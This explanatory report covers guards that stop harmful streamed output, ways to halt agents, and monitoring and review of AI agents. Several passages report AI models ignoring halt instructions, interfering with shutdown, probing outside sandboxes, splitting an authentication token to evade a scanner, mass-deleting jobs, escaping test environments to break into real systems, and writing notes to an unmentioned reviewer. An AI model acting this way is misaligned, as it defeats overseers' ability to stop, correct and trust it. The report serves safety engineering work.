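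A guard that stops harmful responses at the right point can still raise many false alarms on harmless ones. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guard from Alibaba, tested NExT-Guard on harmless responses to two sets of prompts chosen to sound alarming. NExT-Guard flagged 44% of the responses, while Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream flagged 0.45%. On responses to everyday instructions, NExT-Guard flagged only 0.43%. The Alibaba team chose NExT-Guard's threshold itself because no official setting was available, and a better choice might have reduced the false alarms.

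Wang and colleagues got a worse result for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, which wrongly refused 11.4% of their harmless but sensitive prompts. False alarm rates appear to depend so much on the test material that operators can learn little from a published figure without testing the guard on their own traffic.

FreoStream tries to reduce over-refusal by predicting the rest of the response. A small guard judges each token as it arrives. When it flags one, a second version of the same guard writes a short summary of how the response will probably continue, reasons about the text and the summary together, and gives its own verdict. The software stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

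This cut over-refusal from 28.4% for the original small guard to 7.2% when GPT-4o wrote the responses. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction step, since the rate was 28.7% when Wang and colleagues removed it. Attempts to extract harmful content succeeded slightly more often with the step (12.5%) than without it (12.0%). When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses, over-refusal fell less, from 19.4% to 9.4%.

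The model keeps writing while the verifier works on the second verdict. The verifier can produce up to 1,024 tokens of prediction and reasoning before it decides. If this took two seconds, a model writing 80 tokens a second would produce another 160 tokens. An application that shows text immediately would get fewer false alarms, but its users would see more harmful text before the output was stopped. An application with a buffer would have to pause the display whenever the first guard raised an alarm. Most responses never trigger the second step, so most users would not notice a difference.

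### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

A guard that checks every token may run a thousand times on one response. False alarms accumulate over these checks, as they do over an agent's tool calls, and here a single alarm ends the response. If each check has false alarm rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guard checks a 1,000-token response at every token, and each check has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9.5%. Checking every 20 tokens instead would require 50 checks and lower that chance to 0.5%. To keep false alarms to 0.05% of responses with 1,000 independent checks, the guard could make only one error in about two million checks.

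Real checks are not independent, because each one covers nearly the same text as the one before. A guard that doesn't flag the first 300 tokens usually won't flag the first 301. The true rate is therefore between the rate for a single check and the rate the formula gives, and it has to be measured.

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scored each detector in two ways on WildGuard, a collection of responses. The first method counted only the detector's judgement at the last token. The second counted a response as flagged if any token triggered the detector, as it would in live use. ShieldHead is an earlier detector by other researchers.

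| Detector | F1 score, last token only | F1 score, any token |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | 58.5 | 33.1 |
| Kelp without consistency training | 84.3 | 50.9 |
| Kelp with consistency training | 84.6 | 83.3 |

Counting every token can't increase misses, because a response flagged at the last token still counts as flagged. The large drops in the first two rows must therefore come from false alarms. One of the two versions of Kelp would be close to useless for stopping output partway through, even though they look equally good when judged only on complete responses.

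*Consistency training* teaches a detector to keep its judgments steady from token to token. Li and colleagues had labels only for whole responses, so they made assumptions about how harm unfolds within one. They trained Kelp to treat the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and to give the last ten the response's label. In between, they penalised it for switching back and forth and for returning to "safe" after indicating harm. Kelp also keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so its score doesn't depend on the latest token alone.

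Repeated checking hurts an erratic guard but helps one that is too lenient, because it gives the guard more chances to catch harmful output. LlamaGuard3, for example, missed many harmful responses when it judged only the end, and its score rose from 48.1 to 56.0 when a flag at any position counted.

### Constitutional Classifiers++: averaging over a window

Another way to get steady judgements is to average them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system replaces a 2025 design.

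The new system begins with a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that uses the model's own internal calculations. As a language model processes each token, every one of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

Here hₜ contains the activations for token t from all the layers, w contains the weights, and b is a constant. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the score z into a probability of harm. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and −4 gives about 2%.

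The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to calculate anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

During training, they averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

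z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the word "overdose" scores +10 in a harmless passage where the other 15 tokens score −4. That token's score alone would exceed almost any threshold, but the average over all 16 is −3.1, a probability of about 4%, so the response continues. Averaging also slows the reaction to real harm. If harmless tokens score −4, harmful ones score +4 and the threshold is zero, the average crosses the threshold only at the ninth harmful token, about a tenth of a second late at 80 tokens a second. For long technical instructions, avoiding false alarms is worth that delay.

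In live use, the system replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into the previous average. This has a similar effect but stores only one number per response instead of the last 16 scores.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem of judging incomplete text, and Cunningham and colleagues address that in training. Their labels, like those for Kelp, apply to whole exchanges. Take two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". They therefore gave each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score there:

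weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all positions)

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can rate the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even in an exchange that later turns harmful. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a severe penalty. The severe penalty suits live use, where a single flag blocks the rest of the response.

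When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second-stage classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the exchange. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score still counts for slightly more than half of the combined score here, so a high enough probe score can outweigh a mildly reassuring one from the classifier. This is unlike the cascade in Claude Code's auto mode, where the second stage can overturn any flag from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them is more accurate than using either alone.

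They tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it checked a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The 0.05% is for whole queries, so it already includes the effect of repeated checks.

| System | Compute cost relative to the earlier design | Refusals in real traffic |
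|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on request and response | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the new one adds about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to the single classifier in the second row, not the 2025 design.

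Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 test. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design for the new comparison, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third. The new system refuses slightly more than the two systems in the middle rows, which use more compute. Its clear advantage is that it adds only 1% to compute, so it can run on every response.

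### PGuard: a running memory of internal states

*PGuard* describes a guard that also uses the model's internal states. It takes activations from selected layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token, because signs of harm can show up at different depths. It then combines the activations and calculates a score for each category of risk. An operator can set a separate threshold for each category and choose whether crossing it ends the response, steers it or only produces a report.

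The simplest version of PGuard scores each token separately. Two others keep a running memory of earlier tokens and produce steadier scores. About 93% of the responses flagged by the version that uses moving averages had at least 50 consecutive tokens with risk scores above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% for the version without memory. Memory also improved accuracy on complete responses. With Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, the best version with memory had an F1 score of 86.0, compared with 79.5 without it.

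To save time, PGuard can update its memory at every token but calculate a score only at every tenth. The model then writes at most nine tokens before the next score, the same wait as in the exposure example. The score comes from the model's own processing, so it doesn't require a separate 0.2-second check.

The Alibaba team measured how much PGuard slows models with 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters. On the largest, it reduced the rate of output by 0.82% to 2.26%. Across all three, no measure of delay or output was more than 3.6% worse. Kelp caused a similar slowdown, adding 0.43 seconds (1.9%) to a response that took 22.7 seconds to generate. Running a second large model as a guard, by contrast, raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the model alone.

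Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. These percentages exclude the unsafe responses it missed. If it missed one in five, for example, it would have flagged only 69% of all unsafe responses within the first 10% of their tokens. The figures also assume that every token is scored, and scoring only every tenth token would delay some flags slightly.

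The result also doesn't show where the harm began. If PGuard flags a response in the first tenth, that counts as an early success whether the response was harmful from its first sentence or turned harmful halfway through. Some of these flags may therefore be premature alarms like those Fang and colleagues found in other guards.

*PGuard* reports false alarms on 0.14% to 0.24% of harmless responses to everyday instructions and on 4.4% to 5.4% of harmless responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This wide range is a reason not to compare these figures with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from different traffic and covers a much narrower set of dangers. A guard that checks only for weapons can ignore most of the sensitive subjects a general guard has to assess.

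These guards require access to the model's internal states, and each model needs a newly trained guard. A company that runs its own models can use them, but one that rents a model over the internet receives only text, so it has to run a separate guard such as SentGuard or rely on the service's built-in filter.

### What commercial services offer

Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI offer language models with built-in filters. Both services hold text in a buffer by default but let customers turn the buffer off.

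In Bedrock's default mode, the filter scans one or more chunks of the response before sending them to the user. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that this adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk as soon as it is ready and scans it in the background. The documentation states that chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan finishes. If the scan finds such content, the filter blocks any further chunks, but the user keeps those already sent.

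Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information such as names and phone numbers, because the service would have to recognise and cover them before sending the text. A customer who needs masking has to accept the delay.

Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter for Azure in November 2023. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, ten times the exposure in the earlier example and about three seconds of output at 80 tokens a second. In a sample from the documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service starts sending text at once, and the warning that ends the stream covers a range of nearly 1,000 characters. The guarantee applies only to violations the filter detects, so it doesn't limit what a reader may receive when the filter misses something.

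Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that can't remove text after showing it. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants. It strongly advises developers who use the asynchronous filter to act on the warnings, for instance by redacting the text, although the reader may have already seen it. Customers who use this filter also take on some legal risk, because Microsoft's commitment to protect them against copyright claims may not cover text that the filter flags late as copyrighted. In either mode, customers pay for the tokens generated before the filter stops the response.

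Along with the text, the asynchronous filter sends a running count of how many characters it has fully checked. A developer could use this count to show new text to an employee immediately, perhaps in grey until it passes, while sending a script that runs commands from the same response only the text the filter has cleared. The delay matters for the script because it would act on a harmful command within milliseconds.

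## Stopping an agent partway through a task

Cutting off a response leaves a reader with half an answer, but halting an agent's run can leave a database half changed while programs the agent started continue to change it.

Suppose the shop asks the agent to do a larger clean-up and merge 1,000 duplicate records into the customers' main records. The agent writes a script that moves each duplicate's orders to the main record and then deletes the duplicate. It starts the script in the background and turns to writing emails. When a monitor raises an alarm, the script has merged 400 duplicates and moved the orders from number 401, but has not yet deleted that record. In the run of forty, three of the supposed duplicates were real customers. At the same rate, about 30 of the 400 merges are wrong, and finishing the script would add about 45 more.

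### What a halt leaves behind

Ending the agent's loop would prevent further tool calls, but the script is a separate program and would keep processing the remaining records. Any emails the agent had already handed to a mail service would also go out. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran. If it had not, stopping the agent a minute later might have prevented little of the damage.

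Stopping an agent completely means ending its loop, killing the programs it started and cancelling the jobs it queued elsewhere. The operator may also need to revoke the agent's passwords and keys, in case something is still running unnoticed.

Stopping an agent partway through a task is harder when several organisations each control part of the system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

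Once the shop can stop everything, it has to decide how. The table compares three ways.

| Method | State of the 1,000 duplicates | Wrong merges left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 400 merged, 1 half merged, 599 untouched | 30 | Someone has to find and repair number 401 |
| Finish the current record, then stop | 401 merged, 599 untouched | 30 or 31 | The script runs a moment longer |
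| Stop, then roll back | 1,000 untouched | 0 | The shop loses 370 correct merges and perhaps customers' later changes |

Stopping at once is best when even a short delay could allow serious harm, for example if the script is copying customer data to a stranger. For merges, it is usually better to let the script finish the current record, since this risks at most one more mistake and leaves no customer with an empty account. Rolling back requires saved copies, and the operator must kill the script first or it will start merging the restored records again. If the script logged each merge, the shop could reverse only the 30 wrong ones, but someone would have to identify them.

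The shop can avoid the half-merged record by making the move and the deletion a single database transaction, so that the script is safe to kill at any moment. Some tasks have no safe stopping point between the beginning and the end. If an agent is converting 1,000 prices from dollars to euros in a column that doesn't record the currency, stopping it after 400 leaves a price list that nobody can use, and the operator has to finish the conversion or reverse it.

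The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Perez objects that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state or who may order the stop. He notes that anyone can generally stop an escalator safely with one button, but operators must shut down an industrial plant in sequence. The price conversion is more like the plant than the escalator.

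### Asking an agent to stop

An operator can ask an agent to stop or have the surrounding software stop it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compares the two. It defines a standard halt message that tells an agent to issue no more commands and report what it has done. The agent may complete only the minimal step needed to leave things safe, and may not continue just because the task is unfinished.

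In the first experiment, agents based on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carried out a routine health check on a server. The halt message arrived after the first or second command. The agents didn't stop in any of the 40 runs, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task. No agent mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output, while all 20 agents that received it in the conversation acknowledged it and still finished the job.

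Whether an agent stops depends heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the halt message appeared in a command's output. In a later test on a simulated task, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. Munirathinam then had the software that runs the agent scan each tool result for the halt message and end the loop if it found one. This stopped all 120 runs with no further actions, and it didn't stop any of the 60 runs without a halt message.

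Munirathinam acknowledges that the enforced result is true almost by construction. It also applies only between tool calls. A script that merges all 1,000 records within a single call would finish before the software had a result to scan, so the operator would also need a way to stop the script itself.

The rate for requests is low partly because the message appeared in tool output, where agents should be wary of instructions because attackers plant them there. An agent that obeyed every such message would let anyone who could write to a log file shut it down. This doesn't excuse the agents that acknowledged a halt instruction in the conversation and carried on. The task was also harmless, and most of the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to an urgent order.

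Munirathinam cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) in which an agent learned partway through a task that its environment was about to shut down. Several models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so they could finish, in up to 97% of trials for one setup, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. An operator should therefore put the stop mechanism where the agent can't change it.

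Users often want to redirect an agent rather than end its work. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 website tasks. They let an agent get 60% of the way through, then added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. Agents made most of the adjustment within about ten actions. When a requirement was added, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed roughly half of the tasks within ten actions of the change and 55% within thirty. Some of the failures would have happened anyway because the tasks were hard. But an agent that is deleting things can do a lot of damage in ten actions, so a user who spots a dangerous mistake should halt the run first and explain afterwards.

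### What triggers a stop

The simplest triggers are counts of blocked actions. When auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule for Codex, which aborts the current turn (its work on one user message) after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews.

These limits matter because a guard model that refuses an action once may approve a variation of it. Auto mode's guard model missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's tests. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed at least once in three attempts 43% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts 84% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but repeated attempts still raise the agent's chance of success.

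Newer models may be more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When earlier models ran into the limits of the sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after finding new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

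Claude Code's session total can catch denials that are too spread out to trigger Codex's limit, which counts denials within a stretch of 50 reviews. If every sixth review ended in a denial, Codex would never reach its limit, because no such stretch would contain more than nine denials, but Claude Code would reach its total at the 120th checked action. Longer sessions are also more likely to reach the total through false denials, although at a false alarm rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty.

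Neither counter would help with the merges, because both count refusals and a guard model that sees nothing wrong with the script won't refuse it. A limit on the amount of work would help, because it doesn't depend on recognising a mistake. If the shop required someone to check the results after the first 100 merges, about eight customers would have been affected by then instead of 75. The limit would have to count merges, though, because a budget of 30 tool calls or ten dollars' worth of computing would still allow one call to start a script that merges everything.

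A rate limit reduces the harm that accumulates before a monitor fires:

harm before the stop ≤ actions per second × (seconds to detect the problem + seconds to stop)

If the script merges 20 records a second and the monitor takes 20 seconds to stop it, 400 records will already have been merged. At one record a second, only 20 will have been merged, with one or two mistakes among them. The whole task then takes about 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds, which matters little for a job that nobody is waiting for. The software has to impose the limit, because asking the agent to slow down seems to have no effect. When Munirathinam had a server send agents a message asking them to limit their rate, those agents sent as many requests as agents that had received no such message.

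Other monitors judge everything the agent has done so far in the run. Some apply simple rules that depend on earlier actions, such as forbidding the agent from sending any message after it has opened a confidential file. Others give a guard model the whole record, though the HINTBench results suggest that the record may not yet contain the decisive fact.

### Stopping on a prediction

A monitor could also stop a run that is likely to go wrong later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, earlier called Pro2Guard. It models a run as a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A specialist first chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each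 combination of answers is a state, and the specialist marks some as unsafe.

The system then counts how often recorded runs moved between states and estimates each probability as:

P(next state j | current state i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves possible from i. Adding 1 to each count gives a nonzero probability to possible moves that never occurred in the recordings.

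From these estimates, the system calculates the probability that a run will never reach an unsafe state:

P_safe(i) = sum over all next states j of P(j | i) × P_safe(j)

P_safe is the probability that a run never reaches an unsafe state, so it is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a run that has ended safely. The monitor intervenes when P_safe falls below a threshold θ.

Suppose recorded runs include 40 transitions out of the state "stove on, robot out of the kitchen". The robot returned to the kitchen in time in 34 of them and stayed away too long in the other six. Adding one to the count for each of the two possible moves gives an estimated chance of staying away too long of (6 + 1) / (40 + 2), or about 17%. If returning always ends safely, P_safe is about 83%. A monitor with θ = 0.9 would intervene as soon as the robot left the kitchen, while one with θ = 0.7 would not.

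Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini controlling the robot. In one version, the monitor ended the run. In another, it added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent reconsider.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
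| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes but also lost 82% of the completed tasks. At every threshold, stopping the agent lost roughly one completed task for each unsafe outcome it prevented, so the predictions did not separate dangerous runs from safe ones very well. Warning the agent offered a much better tradeoff, preventing about 27 unsafe outcomes per 100 runs and losing about 12 completed tasks. Early predictions are often wrong, and a wrong one does less harm when the response lets the run continue.

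The same trade-off appears in tests with driving software that did not use a language model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report that at θ = 0.7 the monitor warned up to 38.7 seconds before a collision or traffic violation, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios it warned less than a second ahead.

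Once the software has calculated the probabilities, the method takes less than 50 milliseconds per decision on the household tasks. Its main weakness is that it assumes the future depends only on the current state, so if the facts chosen to describe that state leave out something important, more data won't correct the estimate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also learned each model from 30 runs, though by their own analysis they needed at least 185 to guarantee its accuracy. The method is better suited to stoves, since software can check whether one is on, than to the shop's database, where no field records whether two customers are the same person.

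### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies can't be enforced by any monitor that can only halt a run, however accurate the monitor is. Schneider worked out which ones in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor checks each step just before it happens and ends the run if the step would break the policy. It can't use information about what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances.

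Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies that forbid some identifiable bad event. Let σ be a run that breaks the policy, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any continuation. The policy is a safety property if, for every such σ:

there is some i such that σ[..i] followed by τ breaks the policy, for every τ

For some policies, every violation can be detected after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can correct it. One example is "Never delete a record that has an open order." The monitor checks for open orders before each deletion and halts the run if it finds one.

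A monitor cannot enforce the policy "every merge that begins must also finish" by stopping a script partway through. Suppose the script merges a duplicate record by moving its orders to another record and then deleting the duplicate. After moving the orders, the script may still delete the duplicate, so the monitor can never conclude that the script has broken the policy. Halting the run there would itself cause the violation. The monitor could forbid all merges, which would satisfy the policy but defeat the purpose of the task.

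Even a safety property may be unenforceable if halting doesn't prevent the bad event. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may lose access to a resource for more than a set number of seconds. Time keeps passing after a monitor stops the program, so the limit can still be exceeded. If an agent has locked the customer database, halting it might leave everyone locked out for longer.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) study monitors that can do more than halt a program. They treat a monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program attempts and passes on a sequence that may differ. The policies in this table apply their four types of monitor to the shop.

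| Type of monitor | Powers | Example of a policy it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Halt the run | Never delete a record that has an open order |
| Suppression | Halt, or drop an action | No unconfirmed address may remain on a record |
| Insertion | Halt, or add an action | Every merge must have a log entry, written before or after it |
| Edit | Halt, drop or add | Every merge that begins must also finish |

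Under the policy on addresses, an agent may write a provisional address as long as it then overwrites that address with a confirmed one. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either allow the first write, though the confirmed address may never follow, or halt the agent and possibly end a legitimate run. A suppression monitor drops the provisional address and waits. If the confirmed one arrives, the record ends up exactly as it would have without the monitor.

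An insertion monitor adds a log entry before any merge that lacks one. If the agent also adds an entry, the second one does no harm. An edit monitor can hold back the instruction to move the orders until the agent also asks to delete the duplicate, then carry out both. If the second request never comes, neither change takes effect. Atomix and Cordon similarly hold emails until a group of actions is complete.

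The extra power depends on being able to delay or change actions without changing their meaning. Ligatti and colleagues proved that it disappears if the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it processes the next one and the program can attempt actions in any order. All four types of monitor can then enforce exactly the safety properties. This matters for agents because they usually need the result of one action before they choose another. A monitor can hold back an email and report that it is queued, but if it holds back a database search, the agent won't have the results it needs to continue sensibly.

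The rule "merge only records that belong to the same person" is formally a safety property, because a single wrong merge breaks it. But Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may fail to enforce a policy that depends on facts it can't access. When a parent and child share a name and address, the script's actions look the same as in a correct merge. Unless the monitor can check dates of birth or something similar, the shop will probably discover the mistake only when one of them tries to log in.

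## Review after the work is done

When a customer complains that her account has vanished, the shop can review the log of the run that deleted it. The reviewer knows that the deleted record belonged to a real person, a fact that was not available at any earlier check. That makes it worth checking the other pairs for relatives who share a name and an address. The reviewer can also spend an hour on a decision that had to be made in seconds at a gate, and ask a colleague who knows the customers.

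A review can connect steps that are far apart. In one case from OpenAI, a scanner stopped an agent from using an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never had a whole token to match. Each step could pass on its own, but together they were plainly an attempt to get around the scanner, as the agent told the user. A monitor that tracks all the steps can also catch this during the run, and OpenAI has since built one.

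Harm spread over many separate sessions is harder to catch that way. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account against the customer who owned it, and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

Review is also the main way to measure what a gate misses in real use, because the gate's log records each miss as an ordinary approval.

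### From log to repair

Ordinary security logs are not enough for reviewers because they record that a program started or a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. OpenAI (2026) therefore has Codex record the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the tool results and the network requests it allowed or refused. When security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent analyzes these logs for the human security team.

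Two failures at Anthropic show what happens without such a log. In one, an employee whose AI use was not logged set an agent to work on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started others with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

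In the other, a setting turned off a bioweapons filter on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. It also turned off the record of what the filter would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic could still scan the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

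Scoring and triage follow logging. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes how the company reviews its own employees' agents. Guard models score the records, and a second stage discards about 95% of what the main guard model flags. People then read around 50 runs a week. To test the second stage, researchers mixed five records from a staged attack into a day of real traffic, and four of them reached a person.

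Triage can also filter out real incidents. In two runs, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The first stage flagged both runs, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to detect more catastrophic dangers. As in auto mode's cascade, the second stage adds misses. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and triage keeps 80% of those, only 72% reach a person.

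The investigators then try to reverse what the agent did, look for similar cases and prevent a repeat. They may also change the model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

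A new safeguard also needs testing. OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved and ran the model again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The model did not always attempt the same action again, so a rerun without misbehavior is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

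### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published details of a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor runs on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious sessions to people. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from local or unusual setups, is not monitored.

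In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, or fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, and many of those were tests by OpenAI staff. The 0.1% of sessions that the monitor doesn't cover would be 10,000 out of every ten million, ten times the number of moderate alerts.

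In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small pieces, so that no single step looked obviously wrong, before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of the developer's instructions had encouraged this, so it changed the wording. The alert came too late to affect that session, but the new wording applied to every later one. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

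OpenAI doesn't know the monitor's miss rate on real work. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring but limited evidence, because employees report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

A faster monitor would be more useful for security, and OpenAI has raised the possibility of eventually checking actions before they run.

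### When review waits for the end

An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes. But OpenAI's 30 minutes start when the session ends, so in a long session, most of the delay before review comes while the session is still running.

If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into an eight-hour session, it takes another 2,820 actions before the session ends. If it then starts a new task, it takes 180 more before the review 30 minutes later, for a total of 3,000. Cutting that 30-minute delay to one minute would prevent 174 of those actions, or about 6%. Reviewing the session every half hour while it is running would prevent far more.

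This matters more as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It has found that the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time doubles within months. An agent may need much less time than a person, but OpenAI describes long-running models that may act on their own for days or even weeks. An agent that took one action every ten seconds for a day would take 8,640 actions before a review at the end could begin.

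Long records may also be harder to judge. Anthropic tested a monitor on a difficult set of attacks, then surrounded them with harmless text. The monitor caught 87% of the attacks when they appeared alone, 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before them, and 32% with another 200,000 tokens after them. In live use, Anthropic applies the monitor many times during a run, so the 32% figure overstates its weakness there. But it suggests that a single reading at the end of a long run is a poor way to find a brief harmful episode in the middle.

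### How Anthropic found four break-ins

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

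The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a second assessment Anthropic published in September, and, for the June incident, US congressman Greg Casar's letter to the company (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents |
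| June | An internal research model breaks into outside systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review 141,006 test runs |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Anthropic started looking for these incidents because another company had published a similar failure, not because of an alarm. It found them in a day, after they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims it could reach at first had not detected anything either. The evidence had been in Anthropic's test transcripts all along, but the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them.

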